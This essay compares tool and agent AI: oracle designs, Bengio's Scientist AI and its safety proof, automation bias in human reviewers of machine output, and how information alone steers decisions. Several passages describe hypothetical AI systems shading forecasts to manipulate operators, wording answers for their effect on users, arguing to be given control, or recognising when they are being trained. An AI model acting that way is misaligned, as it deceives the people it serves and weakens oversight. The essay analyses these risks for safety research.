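| Plan | Cost (millions) | Yearly chance of a flood | Damage to houses (millions) |
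|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the canal banks | 40 | 0.9% | 0 |
| Build a pumping station | 25 | 0.8% | 0 |
| Keep the canals half a metre lower | 2 | 0.7% | 300 |

The tool recommends lower canals, which leave more room for storm water. It displays the first two columns of figures, and both are correct. But the council never asked about the old houses, which stand on wooden piles that last for centuries under water and rot when air reaches them. Lowering the canals lowers the groundwater, so the piles rot, and some years later the walls begin to crack.

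An agent that scored plans the same way would have chosen the same plan. The display still helps, because an agent might already have opened the sluices, whereas the council has months to consult someone who knows about foundations, provided it knows that it needs to.

Karnofsky could reply that the council should ask the tool to list side effects. An honest tool might list thousands, from the height of moorings to the number of mosquitoes. To rank the cracked houses near the top, it would need a good model of what the residents care about. Yudkowsky's institute was working on problems of this kind, and he thought that building a safe planning tool would require many of the same skills as building a safe agent.

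Comparing more plans makes the problem worse. Suppose one plan in a thousand seems to do little harm only because the question left out the thing it harms most. An engineer who compares five plans has about a 0.5% chance of considering such a plan. A program that compares a million will consider about a thousand of them, and they will tend to rank near the top because they seem to do so little harm.

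Yudkowsky also doubted that programmers could treat displaying the answer as a simple last step, because somebody has to decide what counts as a good explanation. He adapted an example from a LessWrong commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells the patient that he will certainly die soon, and he commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. This could happen if the machine chose its wording according to its effect on the patient. Karnofsky's tool does not do that, so the example is a better objection to a badly designed oracle than to Google Maps. But it shows that "just display the answer" is an incomplete specification for a machine that has to choose among many possible explanations.

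Yudkowsky accepted that a planning oracle, which shows its plans to people, might be the best design. He also admitted that he had made little progress in stating precisely what human approval adds.

### A goal in the machine or a danger in the plan

The suicide and the cracked houses are different kinds of failure. The machine in the medical case selects its words to bring about a result, which makes it an agent by the definition used here. In the canal case, the plan itself is dangerous, and the houses would crack just as badly if the council had found it in a dead engineer's notebook.

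One way to tell these dangers apart is to check whether the machine's answer depends on how the reader would respond to it. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 80%, and the operator raises the gates, closing the port, whenever the screen shows more than 50%. A forecaster with the goal of keeping the port open would display 49%. If the operator lowered her threshold to 30%, it would display 29%. A forecaster without that goal would display 80% in both cases.

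The council can guard against a dangerous plan by consulting more experts, because the plan does not change in response to their questions. This safeguard may not work against a machine with a goal, which may adjust its answers to whatever the experts check. Even a harmless-sounding goal could have this effect. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that an oracle that aimed to answer well might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or simplify the world to make it easier to predict.

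A tool's plan can also turn the tool into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a LessWrong post, imagines a tool that has to find the best plan using the resources its user controls. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be better at the job than anyone else, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool can recommend this without having any ambition, and the advice may be good. The Dutch ministry reached a similar conclusion about its storm surge barrier. But anyone who relies on the machine staying a tool would have to reject that plan.

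### Gwern on why people would choose agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen accepted that tool AIs might be safer but doubted that they would last. His 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, later expanded, makes an economic argument and an argument about intelligence.

The economic argument is that people want results more than advice. A driver wants to be at her destination, and good directions are only a substitute. A person in the loop also limits how much anyone gains from a faster machine. If the person takes a share $h$ of the total time and the machine's part becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

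$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

If the person's part of a task takes half the time, a faster machine can at most double the overall speed. People can also reduce quality. Gwern described chess tournaments in which human players could consult programs. At first the humans chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 human errors, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Yudkowsky had already noted that much software never asks for permission, just as a car does not ask the driver before changing the fuel mixture. Developments in AI since then mostly support Gwern too. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model that can send emails, query databases and run code as an ordinary example of a system with many ways to act. It adds that coding agents already cause harm by making mistakes faster than people can check them. OpenAI's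 pause on tool use had to cover training and evaluation, so by September 2026 the company was using tools to build and test its most capable models. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the same explanation as Gwern, that agents make business sense and users want them.

These developments show what companies chose to build, but not that a tool would be useless or that nobody could require companies to stop at tools. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* that society will eventually have to forbid some profitable but dangerous design, and that a rule against doing anything except displaying pixels on a screen is easier to verify than a limit on how much an agent may affect. He assumed that the oracle had already been made honest, and he added a note in 2022 saying that the post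 no longer reflects his thinking. His point about verification still seems right, although such a rule can be hard to pass when so many products would break it.

### Gwern on why agents would be more intelligent

Gwern considered his other argument more important. He claimed that a system that can choose what to observe and what to compute will also make better predictions, so it will outperform tools even at the job their defenders want them to do.

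Part of the argument is that an agent can do everything a tool can, because an agent that only gives answers is a tool. Since the agent has a larger set of options, its best option is at least as good as the tool's. Gwern noted that the agent still has to learn when acting doesn't help, which takes data and computing power.

Being able to choose observations can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose engineers want to find the water level at which a sea wall starts to leak, which lies somewhere in a 1,024-centimetre range. If they can set the level in a test tank, they can try the middle of the range, see whether the wall leaks, rule out half the range, and repeat. Ten tests locate the answer to within a centimetre. If they have to wait for whatever levels the weather brings, and every level is equally likely, they will need on the order of a thousand observations.

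Gwern found similar gains throughout machine learning. Some programs select which parts of an image to process more. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

But "action" has a very broad meaning here. A program that examines one corner of a photograph more closely chooses where to look, but it doesn't choose its answer for its effect on the reader. Even the engineers' tests in the tank affect hardly anything outside it. The argument gives a good reason to let machines direct their own attention, and sometimes their own experiments, but a much weaker reason to give them goals for the rest of the world.

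A greater worry for defenders of tools is that a pure predictor might contain dangerous planning. Gwern thought this was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could imitate agents. It had learned only to predict text, but people write text for their own purposes, so a machine that predicts it well also learns how people pursue those purposes.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and deep learning pioneer, has developed the most detailed answer to these objections. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates probabilities without preferring any outcome. They wanted it to speed up research, check the actions of other AI systems, and help people build more capable AI safely. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build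 it, as Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*.

Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the range of available actions, and goal-directedness. Karnofsky's proposal mainly limits the actions. Scientist AI is also meant to remove the goals, which requires changing the training data and how the system learns from it.

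The change to the data is called contextualization. A language model trained on "the Earth is flat" often enough will tend to repeat it. LawZero would instead record that a certain person wrote this on a certain date, which is true even though the Earth is round. The system then has to estimate separately, from all its evidence, whether the claim itself is true. LawZero would record only measurements, proofs and the results of running programs as facts.

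Suppose there is a 10% chance that the city's sea wall leaked last night. A watchman reports a leak 90% of the time when there is one, and 20% of the time when there isn't. The chance that he reports a leak is

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 27\%$$

Once he has reported a leak, the chance that the wall really leaked is $0.09 / 0.27$, or about 33%. A model that imitates text learns the 27% chance that he reports a leak. Scientist AI is supposed to give the 33% chance that the leak is real, which is what the city needs to know. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. A separate component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements that might support or undermine the answer, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities too.

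The change to learning is called consequence invariance. Developers train many current models by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for their results, such as a user's approval. LawZero would adjust the Predictor based only on how well it fits a fixed set of data. Nobody could reward it, or choose between two versions of it, based on what happened after people read its answers. Researchers could use records of those events as data for a later Predictor, but only as more facts to explain. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. He has both the ability to influence the result and a reason to do it. The Predictor may also be able to influence events, but its training should give it no reason to.

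The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its answers, and LawZero uses these forecasts as a guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would. Before showing the user this figure, the system uses the Predictor to estimate the chance of harm if the user sees it and if he doesn't. If the chance of harm is 30% when he sees the figure and far lower when he doesn't, the system withholds it.

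### What LawZero has proved and built

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, proved a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would bring too high a risk of serious harm even behind the guardrail. They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how well they fit the training objective. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can increase this share within a band. Then

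$$\text{chance of a dangerous Predictor} \le C \times R$$

If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The inequality is not very surprising, and most of the dispute is about whether $C$ and $R$ are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If a harmful plan needed 20 separate underestimates, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance of all 20 would be $10^{-20}$. But the errors may not be independent. A single misunderstanding about toxins could produce all 20, and the chance might then be close to 10%. As for $C$, they argue that training does not directly favour dangerous Predictors, because it never rewards a Predictor for its effects. That is plausible, but training might still reward some feature that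 happens to correlate with danger. Their proof assumes that this does not happen, and they do not claim to have ruled it out for a real system.

The proof also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the available data, which may differ from what will happen. If nothing in the data connects canal levels to wooden piles, a perfectly honest Predictor could approve the plan that cracks the houses. The proof covers goals inside the machine, but not mistakes caused by missing data.

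Another difficulty is that a system might know something that it cannot or does not express in its answers. In a talk on the project, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie when it expresses high confidence. According to the 2026 paper, its design only partly solves this problem.

Much of the system still has to be built. The paper lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way. LawZero's research page includes an experiment, but it tested existing language models. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. Because developers use one of these disturbances in training, the researchers discuss whether a model could use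 such signals to recognise that it is being trained. The experiment is relevant to how far developers can trust a model's behaviour in training, but it doesn't show that a Scientist AI would work.

Bengio is nevertheless confident. In January 2026, before the proof appeared, he said his new research had changed his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). LawZero was more careful when it released the proof. Its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions and says the paper proposes experiments to test them.

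### Putting a predictor in a loop

Even if the Predictor has no goals, a user can supply one. He writes a short program that lists possible actions, asks the Predictor how likely each is to achieve his goal $G$, carries out the best one, adds the result to the history, and starts again:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a Q(G \mid \text{history}, \text{do } a)$$

Here $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate and $a_t$ is the action at step $t$. This is Karnofsky's calculation with the agent's final step restored, so the program carries out the action it selects. If $G$ is "the port earns more this year than last", the program may keep the flood gates open on nights when they should be closed.

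The Predictor was not an agent. If the user replaced his goal with its opposite, the Predictor would give the same answers to the same questions, and only the program's choices would change. The user could also ask how likely each action is to flood the city and get an honest answer, whereas a machine with its own goal of keeping the port open might lie to him. So a well-meaning user is better off with the Predictor than with an agent whose goals he does not know. But these differences do little to protect the city from a user who doesn't care whether it floods.

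Bengio and colleagues accept that people can build agents around the Predictor, but they want the agency to sit in separate code that people can inspect and the guardrail can restrict. That code then has to make some of the choices. For example, *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that when several different forecasts would each come true if published, the surrounding code has to choose between them. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Bengio also said that the same mathematics could be used to train an agent with similar guarantees. LawZero lists agents as current research, and its safety case for the Predictor does not cover them.

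Fornasiere and colleagues also suggest restricting access, so that a public version might accept only factual questions and refuse questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. That would stop a user from asking the Predictor to imitate a planner, but it would not obviously stop the loop, because "will the port earn more if the gates stay open tonight?" is a factual question. To block it, the guardrail would have to assess the answer's likely effects.

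The loop also makes it more likely that a harmful plan gets past the guardrail, even if nobody intends harm. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand, a person who proposes a single harmful plan will almost certainly get a refusal. But a program that searches millions of plans might submit 10,000 harmful ones, and about ten would pass. If those ten also score well on the user's goal, the program will select one of them. The proof offers no protection here, because it covers neither honest mistakes nor agents that people build around the Predictor.

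## Whether a human decision-maker keeps output and action apart

A city worried about its planning program could require a person to approve each plan before the flood gates move. How much this protects the city depends on how often she rejects bad plans. If she approves nearly all the bad ones, the city is little safer than if the program controlled the gates directly.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong prompt without checking it or despite evidence against it, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. An operator makes a commission error if she raises flood gates on a false alarm while the tide gauge beside her shows low water. She makes an omission error if the forecasting system gives no warning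 during a real surge and she never looks at the gauge.

### Students in a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, worked with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick on the best-known early experiment. They put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, details what appears to be the same experiment.

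Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. Over eight sessions of about eight minutes each, 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, required the student to press a button. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid did not announce six of the events and gave a wrong prompt on six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

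Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, or about 65%, although an instrument they knew to be accurate contradicted each one on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the wrong prompts, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The aid still improved the students' overall scores. Splitting Skitka's averages by what the aid did shows where it helped and where it hurt:

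| What the aid did | Events | Right without the aid | Right with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

(The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other rows from the total, and students without the aid had no wrong prompt to follow. Skitka also counted any response to a silent event as right, so the comparison only works within a row.)

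The aid prevented about 11 mistakes by the students and caused about 6. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about 20% of events, rather than the actual 12%. This comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake caused by the aid had been twice as bad as an ordinary one, the students would have done better without it.

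This may not have been a bias. The students had a lot to watch, and leaving the gauges to an aid that is usually right could be a sensible way to save attention for steering. But they steered no better than students without the aid and found the task just as hard, so it is unclear what they did with any attention they saved.

The students also underestimated the aid's reliability. They guessed that it was about 82% reliable both at announcing events and in its prompts, when the true figure was 94% for each. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about why such errors happen, and this result supports them, since a student can know that an aid often fails and still not look at the gauge. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

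In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested some obvious remedies. Some students worked alone and others in pairs, with a co-pilot who helped to watch the instruments while solving multiplication problems. Half saw the word "Verify" beside every prompt. The students also received one of three kinds of training:

| Training | Wrong prompts followed, out of 6 | Share resisted |
|---|---|---|
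| Told that they could check the prompts | 3.84 | 36% |
| Told that they must check the prompts | 3.31 | 45% |
| Told about commission and omission errors, and to check | 2.59 | 57% |

Training about the errors themselves made a statistically reliable difference, but the co-pilot and the word "Verify" did not, and nothing Skitka tried reduced omission errors. This should discourage a city that hoped to make its flood barrier safer by adding a second operator or a warning label. The participants were students with little at stake, but Skitka reports that a companion study with pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews.

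### Advice on identifying aircraft

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject an algorithm's advice when the evidence favours following it, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment that looked for both tendencies in about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

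Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They first practised on five clear pictures. In the ten real rounds, the aircraft's features were partly or entirely hidden, and participants had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from a supposed human analyst or AI algorithm. The instructions described the analyst or algorithm as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their answer or change it.

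Participants changed their first answer 23% of the time, but those who already agreed with the advice had no reason to change. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right about half the time, so it contradicted about half of all first answers, however skilled the participants were. If nobody abandoned an answer that the advice supported, participants gave way in about 46% of disagreements.

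Changing an answer was sometimes right, so neither percentage is an error rate. The share of changes that were to the correct answer is more useful. Among participants who had done badly in practice, it was about 50% for those who knew least about AI, which is no better than chance, and nearly 70% for those who knew most.

Horowitz and Kahn also found that people's willingness to follow the AI rose and then fell as their background in AI (their knowledge, familiarity and experience using it) increased. The predicted chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background, 25% at the peak and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among complete novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and a better balance among the knowledgeable.

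This pattern cannot show that the novices relied on the AI too little. Advice that is right half the time on a question with two answers contains no information, so a participant who ignored all of it lost nothing on average. Participants could not know this, though, and those told that an adviser had been extensively tested could reasonably expect better advice.

The results also suggest that people defer to other people much as they do to machines. Participants changed their answers most often for the human analyst when the instructions described the adviser as well tested, but more often for the AI when the instructions described it as still in testing.

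Skitka's aid gave short prompts, and Horowitz and Kahn's adviser only named a side. A language model can write several paragraphs of reasons. Those reasons may give the reader something to check, or they may make a wrong answer more convincing, so I would not assume the percentages apply to chatbots.

Horowitz and Kahn defend testing the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. But military crews train together, have other instruments, and know that a mistake can kill people. Official inquiries into two sets of shootdowns show what can still go wrong.

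### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with small Iranian boats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai with about 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner accurately. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the recorded data show the aircraft climbing from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet.

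The tactical information coordinator reported over an internal voice circuit that the aircraft was losing height and gaining speed as it approached, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed the report on to the captain without looking at the readout in front of him. He later said of the crew members who had made the reports, "I had no reason to doubt them". The captain relied on large screens that could not display altitude, and he decided to fire within about 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent.

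The crew believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter. Early in the flight, the ship had briefly received an identification signal that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The signal may have come from a different aircraft on the ground, because the operator had aimed the equipment at the airfield, which military aircraft also used, and had to move its range setting by hand to follow the airliner. Medical officers who assisted the inquiry suggested that once the coordinator was sure a fighter was attacking, stress and fatigue may have led his mind to reject data that did not fit.

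The computer had the altitude right, but the people who relayed it got it wrong, and the crew acted against the correct data. This is therefore not a clear case of automation bias. It does count against the assumption that putting people between output and action can only remove errors. Three other crew members supported the coordinator's report, but the inquiry could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. If they were repeating what they had heard on the circuit, their agreement added no evidence.

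Senior officers disagreed about whether the false report that the aircraft was descending mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last such report "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. The aircraft had come from a military airfield, was flying towards the ship and had not answered repeated warnings, and the captain had less than five minutes to act after learning of the threat. If Crowe was right, the captain might have fired even if he had been told the correct altitude.

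Crowe wanted engineers to look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. This would have changed a machine that only displayed information so that the decision-maker could more easily notice a mistake.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In semi-automatic mode, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system fires only if an operator authorises the launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can refuse a launch in either mode, but in automatic mode the system fires if nobody does anything.

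During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had mistaken the Tornado for a radar-homing missile and fired under its self-defence rules. The Tornado's identification equipment had also failed, which contributed to the accident. The Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* lists as further factors the criteria Patriot used to classify such missiles, its firing doctrine, the crew's training and the battery's autonomous operation.

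Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) reports that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they kept the launchers on standby while the rest of the system stayed in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile found the F-18 while searching for the nonexistent target.

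A person took the last step before the launch, but he either did not know or did not remember what his order would do. The commanders had added a human decision without making sure that the person who made it understood the machine.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control. An Army briefing quoted in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) suggests this would be difficult. According to the briefing, twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills officers needed to keep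 track of aircraft.

Hawley concludes that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He warned the Army about this in 1992, so he has some reason to stress that he was right, but the Defense Science Board reached a similar view of the operators' role.

More human control can also make a weapon too slow to use. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

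### Counting wrong acts

How much a reviewer protects people can be expressed in a simple formula. If a machine makes $N$ recommendations, a share $e$ of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share $c$ of the errors, the number of wrong acts is

$$W = N \times e \times (1 - c)$$

Suppose a targeting program searches intelligence data and recommends 1,000 buildings for attack. It cannot fire anything, and an analyst has to approve each strike. If 100 of the recommendations are wrong and analysts catch 20 of them, the other 80 still lead to strikes.

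| Recommendations | Share wrong | Share of errors caught | Wrong acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 80 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 95% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 20% | 800 |

A more accurate machine can do more harm by making the analysts who review its recommendations careless, but the table shows that this happens only if they were very good to start with. If the share of wrong recommendations falls from 10% to 1% and the analysts stop checking altogether, 1,000 recommendations lead to 10 wrong acts. That is worse than before only if the analysts used to catch more than 90% of the errors. A bigger worry is that a faster program will produce ten times as many recommendations, and the army will act on them because it can.

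The share $e$ is easy to misjudge. In Iraq, American Patriot units fired at 11 targets, and two were friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were wrong. Yet Patriot shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000. As with the American missile warnings, real threats were so rare that a few mistakes made up a large share of the total.

The share $c$ can also be misleading. An analyst who rejected 20% of the recommendations at random would catch about 20% of the errors, but would throw out 180 correct recommendations along with 20 wrong ones. An analyst who rejected everything would catch every error and make the program useless. To tell whether reviewers add anything, we also need the share of correct recommendations they reject, which should be much lower than $c$.

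By this test, Skitka's students did add something, because they resisted about 35% of the wrong prompts and failed to respond correctly to only about 6% of the right ones. Output and action were closely linked in her experiment, but the students did not act on the prompts automatically.

The formula covers only commission errors. If the program fails to flag $M$ things it should have flagged, such as a school that has moved into a building on the list, and people notice a share $d$ of them, people make another $M \times (1 - d)$ mistakes. Students using Skitka's automated aid noticed about 59% of the events it missed.

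### What helps reviewers catch errors

An analyst who reviews 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. Ten analysts sharing the work would have nearly five minutes per recommendation, which might be enough to open the underlying photographs. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds differed in more than time, however, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of haste. Wiener's point about the speed of machines also applies here.

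The analyst also needs evidence that does not come from the program. Radars and satellites that detected no missiles exposed the false alarm of 1979. The crew of a Patriot battery in Iraq had much less to check their display against, because the battery's links to other air-defence systems were poor. But independent evidence is not enough. Skitka's students followed wrong prompts with accurate gauges in view. Analysts could record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, but this may help less than one would hope. Horowitz and Kahn's participants did this and still seem to have deferred to the recommendation in nearly half of the disagreements.

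Finally, the analyst needs the authority to refuse. The duty officer in 1980 had orders to alert the American bomber crews, so he could not have stopped the error even with more time and evidence. Incentives can also weaken formal authority. If an analyst can approve a strike with one click but has to justify each refusal to a superior, she will probably refuse less often. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who failed to stop the missile that hit the F-18. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

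The US military has long required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot, but Hawley says nobody has clearly defined it, and in practice it can mean little more than having somebody at the console. Skitka's method suggests a way to test for it. During exercises, an army could mix known errors into the recommendations a program gives analysts, then count how many errors they approve and how many correct recommendations they reject. If they approved 80 of every 100 errors, the army could give them more time or better evidence, or stop using the program, before relying on their review in a war.

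## Whether information alone can steer what people do

Kamenica (2019) lists three ways to change what people do: change their incentives, make an act easier for them, or give them information. A machine without actuators mostly has to rely on information. An army can measure how often its analysts approve a targeting program's wrong recommendations by inserting known errors. But this test would not detect a program that made only true statements if its designer had chosen which truths the analysts would see.

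Information alone can shape events in at least two ways. Someone can select the evidence that a decision-maker sees, and publishing a prediction can change how likely the predicted event is.

### A test designed by the prosecutor

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She considers both mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

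If the judge hears no evidence, she acquits everyone. If an investigation reveals the truth about every defendant, she convicts 30%. The prosecutor can get more convictions than that without lying. He decides in advance whom to question and which forensic tests to run. The law then requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation. His best design always gives the result "guilty" for a guilty defendant, and also gives it for three in seven innocent ones. For 100 defendants, this means:

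| | Result "guilty" | Result "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |
| Chance of guilt after the result | 50% | 0% |

The judge convicts 60 people, half of them innocent. She knows this, but by her own standard she cannot do better with the evidence she has.

Without the test, she acquits all the defendants and is right about the 70 who are innocent. With it, she correctly convicts 30 and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right about 70. The test adds nothing to her score, which fits Good's theorem, because the theorem guarantees only that free information will not lower her expected score. But 30 innocent people who would have gone free now go to prison, so a signal can have no value to the person who acts on it and still do great harm to others.

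There is a limit to what the prosecutor can achieve. Bayes's rule requires the judge's beliefs after the test to average out to her belief before it, and here $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$. More generally, if the starting probability is $p$ and the decision-maker acts only when it reaches a higher threshold $t$, a truthful sender can make her act in at most a share

$$\frac{p}{t}$$

of cases. In the port city, the chance of a flood is 10% and the operator raises the gates when it reaches 20%. Suppose a rival port secretly owns the company that makes her forecaster. It could design an alarm that sounds before every flood and before four in nine of the other tides. She would close the port for half of all tides, with an expected loss of $0.5 \times 20 = 10$ per tide. That is what she would lose with no forecaster at all, so her own accounts would give her no reason to complain.

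Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who only recommends an act can achieve anything he could by selecting evidence, as long as he designs the recommendations so that the receiver is willing to follow them. A machine that outputs only "convict" or "acquit" could therefore steer the judge as far as one that showed her a whole case file.

The formula suggests that being harder to convince is a defence. Robertson extends the example to a judge who is loss-averse about convicting the innocent. If her loss from a wrongful conviction is twice her gain from a correct verdict, she convicts only when the chance of guilt is at least 75%. The prosecutor can then get at most 40 of 100 defendants convicted, 30 of whom are guilty. The judge is now right about 90 defendants instead of 70, because her stricter standard forces the prosecutor to run a better test. Robertson adds that the prosecutor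 must know exactly how loss-averse she is. If he had designed his test for a threshold of 50%, this judge would acquit everyone.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's most important assumption is that the prosecutor cannot hide or distort a result once he has it. Few people who use a chatbot or a search engine know how it selects what it shows them, and it doesn't have to show them the rest. If the judge wrongly believed that the test was perfect, a test that always returned "guilty" would lead her to convict all 100 defendants. So the 60 convictions are what the prosecutor can get from a judge who makes no mistakes in reasoning and whom he never deceives, and a sender may be able to influence real people more than that.

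### How far chatbots change people's minds

Since 2025, researchers have run several large experiments on how much AI-produced information can sway people. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the American election of 2024 or the Canadian or Polish election of 2025. The conversations changed people's preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* puts the American effect at nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale after about six minutes. According to a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect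 in a real campaign could differ.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people to find what makes a model persuasive. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Size mattered less. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that a tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 percentage points. The more effective methods worked by getting models to supply more information, but they also made that information less accurate, presumably because a model that has to keep producing facts starts to run out of true ones. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling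 than the truth.

Unlike these experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, then rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

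| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

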